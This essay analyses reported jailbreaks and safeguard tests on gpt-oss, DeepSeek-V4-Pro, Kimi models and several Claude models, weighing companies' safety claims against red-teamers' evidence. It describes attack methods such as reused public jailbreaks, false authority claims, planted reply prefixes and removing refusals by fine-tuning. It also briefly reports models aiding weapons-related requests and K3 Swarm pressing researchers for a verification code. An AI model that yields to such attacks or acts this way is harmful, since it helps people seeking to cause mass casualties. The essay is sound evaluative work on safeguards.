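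Gülen (2025) wrote in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* that OpenAI had emphasized the models' security against jailbreaks and credited "extensive adversarial training". Adversarial training usually means training a model on attacks to make it resist them. In the model card section with that title, OpenAI describes nearly the opposite, fine-tuning copies of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did train the released models to resist jailbreaks, by teaching them to reason about its safety policies before answering, but it reported only that their resistance was on par with o4-mini's.

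### The worst-case fine-tuning test

OpenAI's more important safety claim was that gpt-oss would not be very dangerous even after an attacker had removed its safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tested this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

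The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever it complied with a harmful request. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, but its score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions did not drop. A well-equipped attacker could do the same, which would make the StrongReject results irrelevant.

They then trained the model in dangerous skills. For biology, they trained it to browse the web better and gave it specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols in which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a program or system to retrieve hidden text.

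The released model scored zero on long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline, which showed that the refusals had concealed a great deal of relevant knowledge. Even after extra training on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at that skill, which is probably closer to what a novice in a laboratory would need.

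OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below "High" capability by comparing it with o3, which it had already judged to be below that level. In OpenAI's internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model was one point ahead of o3 on one benchmark and behind it on the rest. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, it was three percentage points behind. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found the fine-tuned model roughly level with o3.

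The second comparison was with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open-weight models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. OpenAI inferred that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what an attacker could already do.

The comparison with o3 depends on whether OpenAI's researchers could get about as much out of gpt-oss as a future attacker could. They used an advanced training system, which makes their test much more informative than a refusal score. But the weights will remain available, so attackers can keep trying for years with better techniques and tools. OpenAI conceded in the model card that its capture-the-flag results were probably lower bounds on what the model could do.

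The comparison with other open models is biased in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, so they understated how dangerous those models could become, and gpt-oss probably added less danger than the scores suggest. But if each developer compares its new model with the last open release, a series of small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single release looking important.

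OpenAI also tried a safeguard that fine-tuning can't simply switch off. Before the main training, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction in biology data, and compared the two. The models performed similarly on biology, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

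OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR (2025) wrote that it had made 17 recommendations under an "intentionally narrow" scope. Each had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. The reviewers improved the test by commenting on OpenAI's method, but they did not fine-tune the model themselves.

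### Pliny's jailbreak and the red-teaming challenge

Pliny posted screenshots on X in which gpt-oss appeared to give instructions for making methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails and the nerve agent VX, and for writing malware. He commented, "Took some tweakin!" According to Gülen, the post came within hours of the release, and the method resembled the one Pliny had used on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Nerve-agent instructions are more serious than the petrol-bomb recipes that security firms got from GPT-5 that week. But Gülen's account does not include an expert assessment of the VX answer or a count of failed attempts, and it does not identify which of the two models Pliny attacked. The screenshots are evidence that the model engaged with four forbidden subjects, but they do not show a universal jailbreak as Anthropic defines it.

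They also contradict little that OpenAI had claimed. OpenAI had reported that known jailbreaks sometimes worked and that its own researchers had removed the refusals entirely. The jailbreak does count somewhat against the description "relatively robust to known jailbreaks", because Pliny used an old method, although he apparently had to adapt it first.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago's XLab, reached a more favourable view after attacking gpt-oss-20b for about 15 hours. They called it "exceptionally robust to black-box jailbreaks", meaning attacks by someone who can only send prompts and read the replies. They also noted that some open-source users resented the models' caution. Their finding is compatible with Pliny's, since a model can be hard for most people to jailbreak and still be jailbroken by an unusually practised attacker. Their finding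 is more relevant to the typical user, but an open-weight model also has to withstand the best attackers, because anyone can copy a jailbreak prompt once it is published.

On the day of the release, OpenAI also opened a public red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss-20b on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, with a $500,000 prize fund. The contest drew more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, a German machine-learning centre whose member Shuo Chen led one of the successful teams. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities. A reworked version of an old jailbreak would have been a weak entry, even if Pliny had submitted it privately.

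The contest did find new weaknesses. Chen's team studied flaws in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about policy, the method OpenAI had used to train gpt-oss to refuse. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account of the closing workshop, the participant ndurner highlights a project that overcame the model's ranking of whose instructions to follow, an area where OpenAI had already reported poor results. When a company pays for jailbreaks of a hosted model, it can use the reports to fix that model for everyone. OpenAI could use these findings in its later models, and developers could use them to strengthen their own copies of gpt-oss, but copies attackers already had would not change.

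### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the old jailbreak

The Chinese developer DeepSeek already had a poor record on jailbreaks. In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model and that all 50 had worked.

FAR.AI, the safety organisation that had looked for gaps in GPT-5's biological safeguards, tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three simple attacks each succeeded almost every time on requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

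| Attack | Attacker's time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text planted at the start of the model's reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first result is the most damaging. Someone had shared this jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, and it worked on the new one without changes. DeepSeek could have tried it before release and trained the new model to resist it, but it either didn't do this or tried and failed.

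FAR.AI stressed that nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model after release. But it ran all its attacks through DeepSeek's own paid interface, where the company can add a classifier, block a known prompt or close an account. The results therefore show safeguards failing on a service DeepSeek controlled. They almost certainly apply to downloaded copies too, since these have the same refusal training and normally no extra filter.

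This is a much stronger demonstration than Pliny's screenshots. The same text worked across several kinds of weapon and attack, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The text comes close to meeting Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, though the researchers did not publish the model's answers or measure how much those answers would help someone build a weapon. Their post also doesn't give the number of requests behind the percentages.

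A buyer who tested the model with a few direct questions and saw it refuse them all could reasonably conclude that it was safe, but these figures show that the buyer would be wrong. Refusal rates are therefore of little use for assessing a model unless they come with attack success rates. Struppek and colleagues quote no launch promise from DeepSeek that the figures would contradict.

Some companies that run DeepSeek's models for customers treat a low refusal rate as a selling point. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* advertises "zero refusals" from a later version across 840 security tasks. Security researchers often find refusals a nuisance, so the claim makes commercial sense. It also suggests that firms hosting a developer's models may do little to reinforce its safeguards.

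Keeping a model's weights private gives its developer the chance to add strong safeguards, but some developers use that chance much better than others. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

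### Kimi K2.6, K3 Swarm and Moonshot's reply

Mindgard, a British AI security testing company, jailbroke two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot in July 2026. Newsbomb's *«Τρομοκράτες με AI»*, citing the Daily Mail, reports that Mindgard's founder, the Lancaster University professor Peter Garraghan, said the models had produced functional instructions for making sarin. He also listed malware, assassinations, shooting down aircraft and a terrorist attack on the London Underground.

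Calling the answers "functional" overstates what Mindgard had demonstrated. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* and Kauno diena's *„Pagalbininkas*, both recounting the BBC's reporting, note that the company had not shown whether the answers would work in practice. Mindgard maintained that the safeguards should have prevented such conversations in the first place. It also withheld the main details of its method, which keeps the jailbreak from malicious users but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

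Garraghan said that a jailbroken Kimi would discuss anything and offer further dangerous ideas unprompted, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). If so, the technique worked across many topics, but these reports include no attack success rate, and Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming findings.

Some of Mindgard's other findings concern Moonshot's online service more than the models themselves. Mindgard believed attackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computers and connect to the internet. Newsbomb also reports that when the researchers tried to spread the jailbreak to other Kimi accounts, K3 Swarm pressed them for a phone verification code so it could open one. Moonshot can fix weaknesses like these because it controls the computers and the accounts.

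Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later, then published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked the company for comment. Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was discussing the results with Mindgard, and it began an internal review. In an email to Mindgard, Moonshot said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

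Moonshot's reply does not conflict with Mindgard's findings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request and still failed against nearly every attack, and Kimi could have the same weakness. To answer the findings, Moonshot would need to say how often its models refused jailbreak attempts. The press reports quote no safety promise from Moonshot at launch, so Mindgard's results most directly test the company's claim about refusals, which it made only after the jailbreak became public.

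The same Kimi model may also have different safeguards depending on where it runs. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, where a filter was active, with the official weights on another company's computers, where there was none. He also turned off the model's reasoning in the second setting, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. It does confirm that a customer can get K3 without the filter by choosing a different host.

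Moonshot's delay mattered because the company was about to lose control of K3. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Moonshot made K3 available on its own service on 16 July and was due to release the weights by 27 July, the day of Mindgard's first email. Even a prompt reply would probably have come too late to retrain the model before the release, although Moonshot could have postponed it. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, people had been able to download K3 for weeks by the time it contacted Mindgard, and any repair would protect only those who used Moonshot's service or chose to install a newer version.

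## Chemical-weapons guidance reported from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

FAR.AI got text about sarin from Claude Opus 4 more than a year before Mindgard got text about the same nerve agent from Kimi. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025 with its strictest safeguards to date. It opened the announcement by saying these would limit the risk of people using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in a footnote it limited them, for the time being, to biological weapons. Sarin is a chemical weapon, so FAR.AI's result is evidence against the opening claim but not against the narrower one in the footnote.

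### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, the day it released Opus 4. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that its newest model had crossed a danger threshold. It did not claim that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the new protections. Anthropic's longer report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), defines the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons.

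Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the safeguards target universal jailbreaks rather than narrow ones or single facts such as sarin's formula. After consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and other experts, the company expected a novice to need "dozens of queries" over weeks or months to make a weapon. A jailbreak would therefore be really useful to such a person only if it worked on most questions in the field and left the model's answers accurate and detailed.

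The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, asked how a system that might give away sarin's formula could withhold a many-step method for something worse. Part of his answer was that a long project gives the developer many chances to notice. Suppose each harmful question has a 5% chance of being caught, independently of the others. The chance of asking 40 of them unnoticed is then

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. A universal jailbreak destroys this protection, because the trick that hides the first question also hides the other 39. That is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, though it doesn't make narrow ones harmless. When Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers, the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that it counted only universal jailbreaks. He thought that a technique which worked on some of the forbidden questions would also have exposed concerning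 gaps.

Anthropic partly conceded this, acknowledging that a novice might get a useful plan from a model in a short session and then carry it out over months without AI. It "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis because it thought them less likely, but it expected the safeguards to reduce the risk from them too.

Anthropic made one prediction that outsiders could in principle check. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That allows up to 36 to 73 days a year, so one public jailbreak in launch week would not have contradicted the prediction. Anthropic's bug bounty offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal CBRN jailbreaks. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported on launch day that the programme had found one. Anthropic had patched it and paid the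 finder $25,000.

### The footnote on biological weapons

In its announcement, Anthropic described the new measures as a way to prevent help with "CBRN-weapons related tasks of concern". In footnote 3, attached to that phrase, it wrote that the measures were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons", which it believed "account for the vast majority of the risk". It was also "evaluating a potential expansion in scope to some other CBRN threats". Anthropic repeated the restriction in a footnote to the longer report, without the reason.

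The new classifiers did not cover chemical weapons at launch. For questions about these weapons, Opus 4 still had the older ASL-2 protections, chiefly refusal training. Anthropic considered those protections a weak barrier, writing in its safeguards report that many publicly known universal jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most current models.

The tests that Anthropic ran on its release-candidate classifiers match the footnote. All the automated ones it reported were about biology.

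| Test | Share of prompts or answers blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's own biology uplift trial | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions disguised with known jailbreaks, about 10,000 variants | 99.7% |

The first two rates are low partly by design, since both benchmarks leave out the questions closest to the threats that concerned Anthropic. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 likewise has only one short entry on chemical risks, beside a long series of biological tests. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a later appraisal of four developers, judged that Anthropic had published decent evidence of robustness, though not a full safety case. The only part of that evidence that concerned chemistry was a public challenge earlier in 2025, which had questions about chemical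 weapons but used different classifiers from the ones Anthropic deployed.

Journalists described the protections more broadly. According to TIME, the ASL-3 measures were appropriate for a system that could substantially increase a novice's ability to make or use "chemical, biological or nuclear weapons". NBC DFW explained the purpose of the new controls by quoting Anthropic's opening sentence, which named all four kinds of weapon. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which criticized the company, also explained ASL-3 in terms of CBRN weapons. These descriptions matched the opening of the announcement and Anthropic's definition of the threshold. In TIME's account, the closest thing to a hint of the narrower scope came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who gave COVID and a more dangerous flu as examples of what someone might try to make.

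### Pliny's jailbreak and FAR.AI's six-hour test

Pliny jailbroke Opus 4 on the day of its release. thezvi was unsurprised, and added the qualification "at least for the basic stuff".

*Claude 4 You* was also posted on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter writing as an Anthropic employee said that Pliny's result concerned chemical weapons. The result is therefore weak evidence about the new classifiers, which Anthropic had trained on biology.

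FAR.AI went further in about six hours of testing. Its Adam Gleave, quoted by thezvi, said the team got past the input filter with "a simple, repeatable trick in the initial prompt", after which the filter flagged none of their later questions. The output filter blocked so few answers that the team at first thought there wasn't one. When it did block an answer, rephrasing the question usually got a helpful reply.

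Gleave introduced the finding by writing that Anthropic thought Claude 4 could give terrorists significant uplift, meaning help beyond what they could get elsewhere. This overstated Anthropic's position, because the company had written that it could not rule out such uplift.

His account describes how the filters failed but includes no assessment of the sarin text, so it doesn't show whether a chemist would have found the instructions workable. FAR.AI had no rival chatbot to promote, although an organisation that tests safeguards improves its reputation by breaking them.

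thezvi called the technique a universal jailbreak. Gleave's description supports part of that label, since one opening trick carried the team through a series of questions without further work on the input filter. A test on a single nerve agent can't show that the trick would work across the whole class of chemical weapons, let alone on the biological questions that worried Anthropic most.

The bypass took six hours, less than a fifth of the 33 hours that the fastest successful entrants needed in Anthropic's earlier public challenge, where the classifiers were trained to block chemical-weapons questions. The most likely explanation is that the deployed classifiers protected much less against chemistry questions. A filter trained on biology would let most chemistry through, which fits Gleave's remark that his team's first answers triggered nothing. Still, Anthropic wrote in the longer report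 that the new measures "often do prevent" people from getting sarin's formula, although this was not their purpose.

### Whether sarin was out of scope

A commenter under a LessWrong blog post replied that nothing Pliny or FAR.AI had done was in scope for "our strongest ASL-3 protections", because both attacks were chemical and Anthropic was applying those protections only to biology. This follows directly from the footnote, though it was not a company statement. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic had added the footnote after the jailbreaks and looked for old copies of the page. The earliest ones they could find already had it.

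The body of the announcement, read alone, gives a different impression. Anthropic used the abbreviation CBRN throughout and named biological weapons only when spelling it out. It wrote that it had trained the classifiers on "CBRN-related prompts and completions" and that they blocked "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information".

Its one example, sarin's formula, also suggested that chemical weapons were covered. Anthropic excluded the formula as a single, commonly available fact, which naturally suggests that the measures were meant to stop someone from getting the whole method. If chemical weapons were not covered at all, the formula was out of scope for that reason alone, and Anthropic had no need to mention how easy it is to find. An ordinary reader would therefore have been right to feel misled by the body of the text, even though the footnote was accurate.

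A professional tester has less excuse for the mistake, because the word "exclusively" is unambiguous and the footnote is attached to the phrase that defines the scope. FAR.AI's researchers later accepted this point. They said they had overlooked the footnote when they wrote their first posts and had not meant to mislead anyone.

Even with the footnote, one claim in Anthropic's longer report was wrong for chemical weapons if taken literally. The company said it believed its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's CBRN-related capabilities, which was the test its own policy set for ASL-3. Knowledge of how to make sarin is a CBRN-related capability, and a tester got past the safeguards in an afternoon, without needing to be very persistent.

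In the safeguards report, Anthropic defended its approach by interpreting the policy as a requirement to find the likeliest routes to catastrophe and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It acknowledged that other readings would demand "more comprehensive coverage", and that its protection was weaker against approaches to CBRN weapons "different from the ones we've focused on". On Anthropic's interpretation, a gap in chemistry is compatible with the standard as long as biology accounts for most of the risk. But readers had to read the third and most technical document to learn that Anthropic meant this by "robust".

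The judgement about risk is reasonable, since some viruses can spread from person to person and sarin can't, but not everyone agrees with how Anthropic acted on it. An article in TIME on gaps in AI security, which used sarin as its example, argued that companies concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, and that tests on pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for chemical weapons because the technical steps are entirely different. FAR.AI's result supports the second argument, because little of whatever protection Anthropic had built for biology carried over to chemical weapons.

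Extending the classifiers to chemistry would probably have blocked some harmless work in agriculture and toxicology, because sarin belongs to the same chemical family as many pesticides. Anthropic was trying to keep false positives low and had set a lower target for the deployed system than for the one in its public challenge. It may have decided that covering chemical weapons was not worth the additional refusals, though the reason it gave was the distribution of risk.

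FAR.AI's later work is a fairer test of the promise. Its researchers found a general method of getting past the filters on biological questions as well. They estimated that it took about 40 person-hours, and they reported the weakness, which was then patched. The finding is clearly within the footnote's scope, but it received much less attention than the sarin text. Anthropic had expected a jailbreak to take a similar amount of time. It set its bounty on the assumption that a skilled tester might need about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, which makes the top reward worth $520 an hour.

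A forty-hour delay is long for a hobbyist in launch week, but on its own it would hardly matter to someone prepared to spend months making a weapon. Anthropic's case depends on that person having to send many suspicious questions while looking for a jailbreak, and on its monitoring detecting them. FAR.AI's work doesn't test this, because its researchers were going to report what they found anyway. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that by July 2026 FAR.AI's chemical attacks on Claude Fable 5 were failing, as were its biological and cyber attacks.

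### AIM Intelligence and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, again under ASL-3 (*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*). Within days AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that sells AI security products, announced that it had bypassed the model's safeguards in 30 minutes. In a press release carried by CIO Influence (*Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*), the company claimed to have obtained detailed instructions for making "biochemical weapons including sarin gas and smallpox virus".

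The press release gives the model's release date as 6 February, and Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026) repeats it. The date in the United States was almost certainly 5 February, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists corrections starting on 6 February, and Anthropic had already issued an edition without them. The time difference probably explains AIM's date. Seoul is 17 hours ahead of California in winter, so anything published after 7 a.m. on the 5th in San Francisco appeared on the 6th in Korea. Intelligibberish puts AIM's announcement five days after the release, which makes it 10 or 11 February.

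AIM wrote that it had succeeded "in just 30 minutes following its release", which could mean that the attack took half an hour or that it ended within half an hour of the model's release. Intelligibberish took it to mean the first. AIM also described its work as "controlled red-team testing", which suggests that the developer had given permission, but a firm can also use the phrase for tests it runs on its own initiative.

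Everything known about the output comes from AIM, a security vendor, which says the model produced text on two subjects. CIO Influence published the company's own text, and Intelligibberish retold it without repeating the test. No outside chemist or virologist seems to have assessed the answers, and Anthropic does not appear to have replied in public. The press release's headline referred to a "Critical Security Gap in Agentic AI Systems", which goes well beyond this evidence, since a model can write instructions for a weapon without acting as an agent.

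Of the two subjects, smallpox matters more for judging Anthropic's claims. It is a virus, so it falls within the biological scope of the original footnote, which therefore can't excuse a real success there. The footnote might still excuse a success on sarin, depending on whether Anthropic had extended its strongest classifiers to chemical weapons in the nine months since Opus 4. Anthropic was at least testing more broadly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a new version of the classifiers and measures it on a set of "target CBRN queries".

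Testers in that study spent more than 1,700 hours attacking systems. None found a universal jailbreak that consistently got the new system to give highly detailed answers to all the target questions. The researchers also ran the new system on real traffic in "shadow deployment", which normally means that a classifier records its verdicts without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, and needed far less computing power.

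If a universal jailbreak of that system took half an hour to find, testers should have found thousands in 1,700 hours. The simplest explanation is that AIM had a narrow jailbreak, or one that gave poor answers. This would be consistent with the study, since finding no universal jailbreak does not rule out narrower ones. The researchers also measured how often and how quickly testers found vulnerabilities. The new system was the most robust of those they evaluated, but testers may still have found some vulnerabilities in it. The classifiers guarding Opus 4.6 in its first week may also have been weaker than the ones in the paper. AIM could have distinguished between these explanations by privately giving an independent expert the full conversations and the number of failed attempts.

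In 2026, GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, published an image of a jailbreaker bypassing Opus 4.6's biological safeguards with what it called a technical exploit. GNET's researchers were not selling a security product, and their separate example makes AIM's general claim more believable. But an image of one bypass is not evidence about AIM's smallpox text or about how long a novice could have kept the exploit working.

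Anthropic disclosed a different weakness at almost the same time. It wrote in a 10 February report on sabotage risks that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had both shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests where the model operates a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models had at times knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways".

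Anthropic was not replying to AIM, and the two findings are hard to compare. Anthropic described small contributions in its own evaluations, whereas AIM claimed to have obtained detailed instructions through an attack. Anthropic's finding is better established, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure in its own flagship model. It also concerns the model's own willingness to help, which refusal training is supposed to govern. That training was the main barrier to help with chemical weapons when Opus 4 came out.

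## Claude Fable 5 and the US order that took it offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it took the model offline for everyone until 1 July.

Pliny the Liberator had also announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 that week, and it was easy to confuse this with Amazon's finding, though the two were different. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that Fable 5 had guardrails "to ensure that it can't be used to create cyberattacks" and that this restriction "was bypassed within days". Anthropic's launch claims were more careful than Schneier's description of the guardrails.

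### What Anthropic claimed on 9 June

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on the same day, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a similar group. It hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", so by releasing Fable 5 it was in effect claiming to have them. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

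Anthropic qualified its main safety claims in the launch post. It called Fable 5 "made safe for general use" but said it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. Its bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. An outside partner got no harmful cyber answers, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques, though it sent only single messages.

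Anthropic also gave a less obvious warning. After describing its automated attacker's simple hacking tasks, it wrote that it had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks" on more complex and realistic ones, which implies that the attacker had sometimes succeeded on the simple tasks. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect that someone would soon use a narrow jailbreak to get Fable 5 to do a modest piece of cybersecurity work.

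### The fallback to Opus 4.8 and the safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers look for requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, instead and tells the user.

Anthropic sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones, because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. FAR.AI had got its sarin text from Opus 4 when Anthropic's strongest classifiers did not cover chemical weapons. Fable 5's classifiers should stop questions about sarin simply because the topic is chemistry.

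Users find a fallback to Opus 4.8 less annoying than a refusal, but it makes jailbreak claims harder to check because Opus 4.8 may have written an answer that appears in a Fable 5 conversation. Unless a screenshot includes the fallback notice, a reader can't tell which model's safeguards failed.

Anthropic also set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks, so a boundary set exactly where harm begins would let some harmful requests through. Anthropic set the boundary well within the harmless range, so that most of the requests that get through by mistake are harmless too. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

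After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
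| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false positive |

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far past this boundary they reach. Minor jailbreaks get answers only from inside the safety margin, while harmful narrow jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks reach beyond it. As of 30 June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

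A wide margin makes serious jailbreaks harder to find, but it makes trivial ones easier because testers have more harmless behaviour to unblock. It also gives the company the convenient defence that a finding fell inside the margin. Anthropic published its list only after the dispute with the government, so in early June outsiders had no detailed standard for judging Amazon's result.

### Pliny's screenshots

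Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he used several AI agents to prompt the model and said he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not count a leaked one as a security failure.

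An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company had examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to generate truly dangerous content.

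Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. In the ordinary sense, talking Fable 5 out of a justified refusal is a jailbreak. Anthropic used the word only for a technique that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that definition, the methods security firms used to get Molotov cocktail recipes from GPT-5 would not have been jailbreaks either. The definition is a sensible test of how dangerous a finding is, but it lets a developer deny a jailbreak that most users would recognise.

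The four subjects also tested different safeguards. Anthropic's launch post does not list explosives or psychological manipulation among the areas its new classifiers covered, so answers on those subjects probably tested little beyond refusal training. Anthropic was sending most chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so either model may have written the chemistry answers. If Fable 5 wrote them, a classifier let them through, perhaps correctly if they were as general as Anthropic said. If Opus 4.8 wrote them, they show nothing about Fable 5. The fallback to Opus 4.8 would explain Anthropic's remark about outputs from another model, but SecurityWeek does not identify that model.

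Anthropic's reply is plausible, but it rests entirely on the company's word, because only Anthropic could compare the screenshots with its own records. SecurityWeek reported both accounts without testing the jailbreak. A review of usage can only find misuse that the reviewers know how to recognise. Pliny's evidence is weak in the same ways as his earlier posts, because it includes no count of failed attempts and no expert assessment of the answers.

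0DIN, a company that sells tools for scanning AI systems, reported that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. It called this a minimum because the suspension had cut its testing short. Anthropic's outside partner had tried 30 public techniques, and none worked. Both results can be true, since the partner made only harmful cyber requests, and a technique can fail on those while working on subjects that no classifier covers. 0DIN has an interest in reporting a higher number and advertised its scanner beside the finding.

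### Amazon's call and the order of 12 June

Amazon had little obvious reason to embarrass Anthropic, since it is a major investor in the company and its cloud customers can use Claude. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which cites unnamed sources, Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share a report. The sources said the report showed how Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5 and reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios did not name them, so it is unclear whether any were competitors with something to gain.

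An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Another source, close to the company, said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected.

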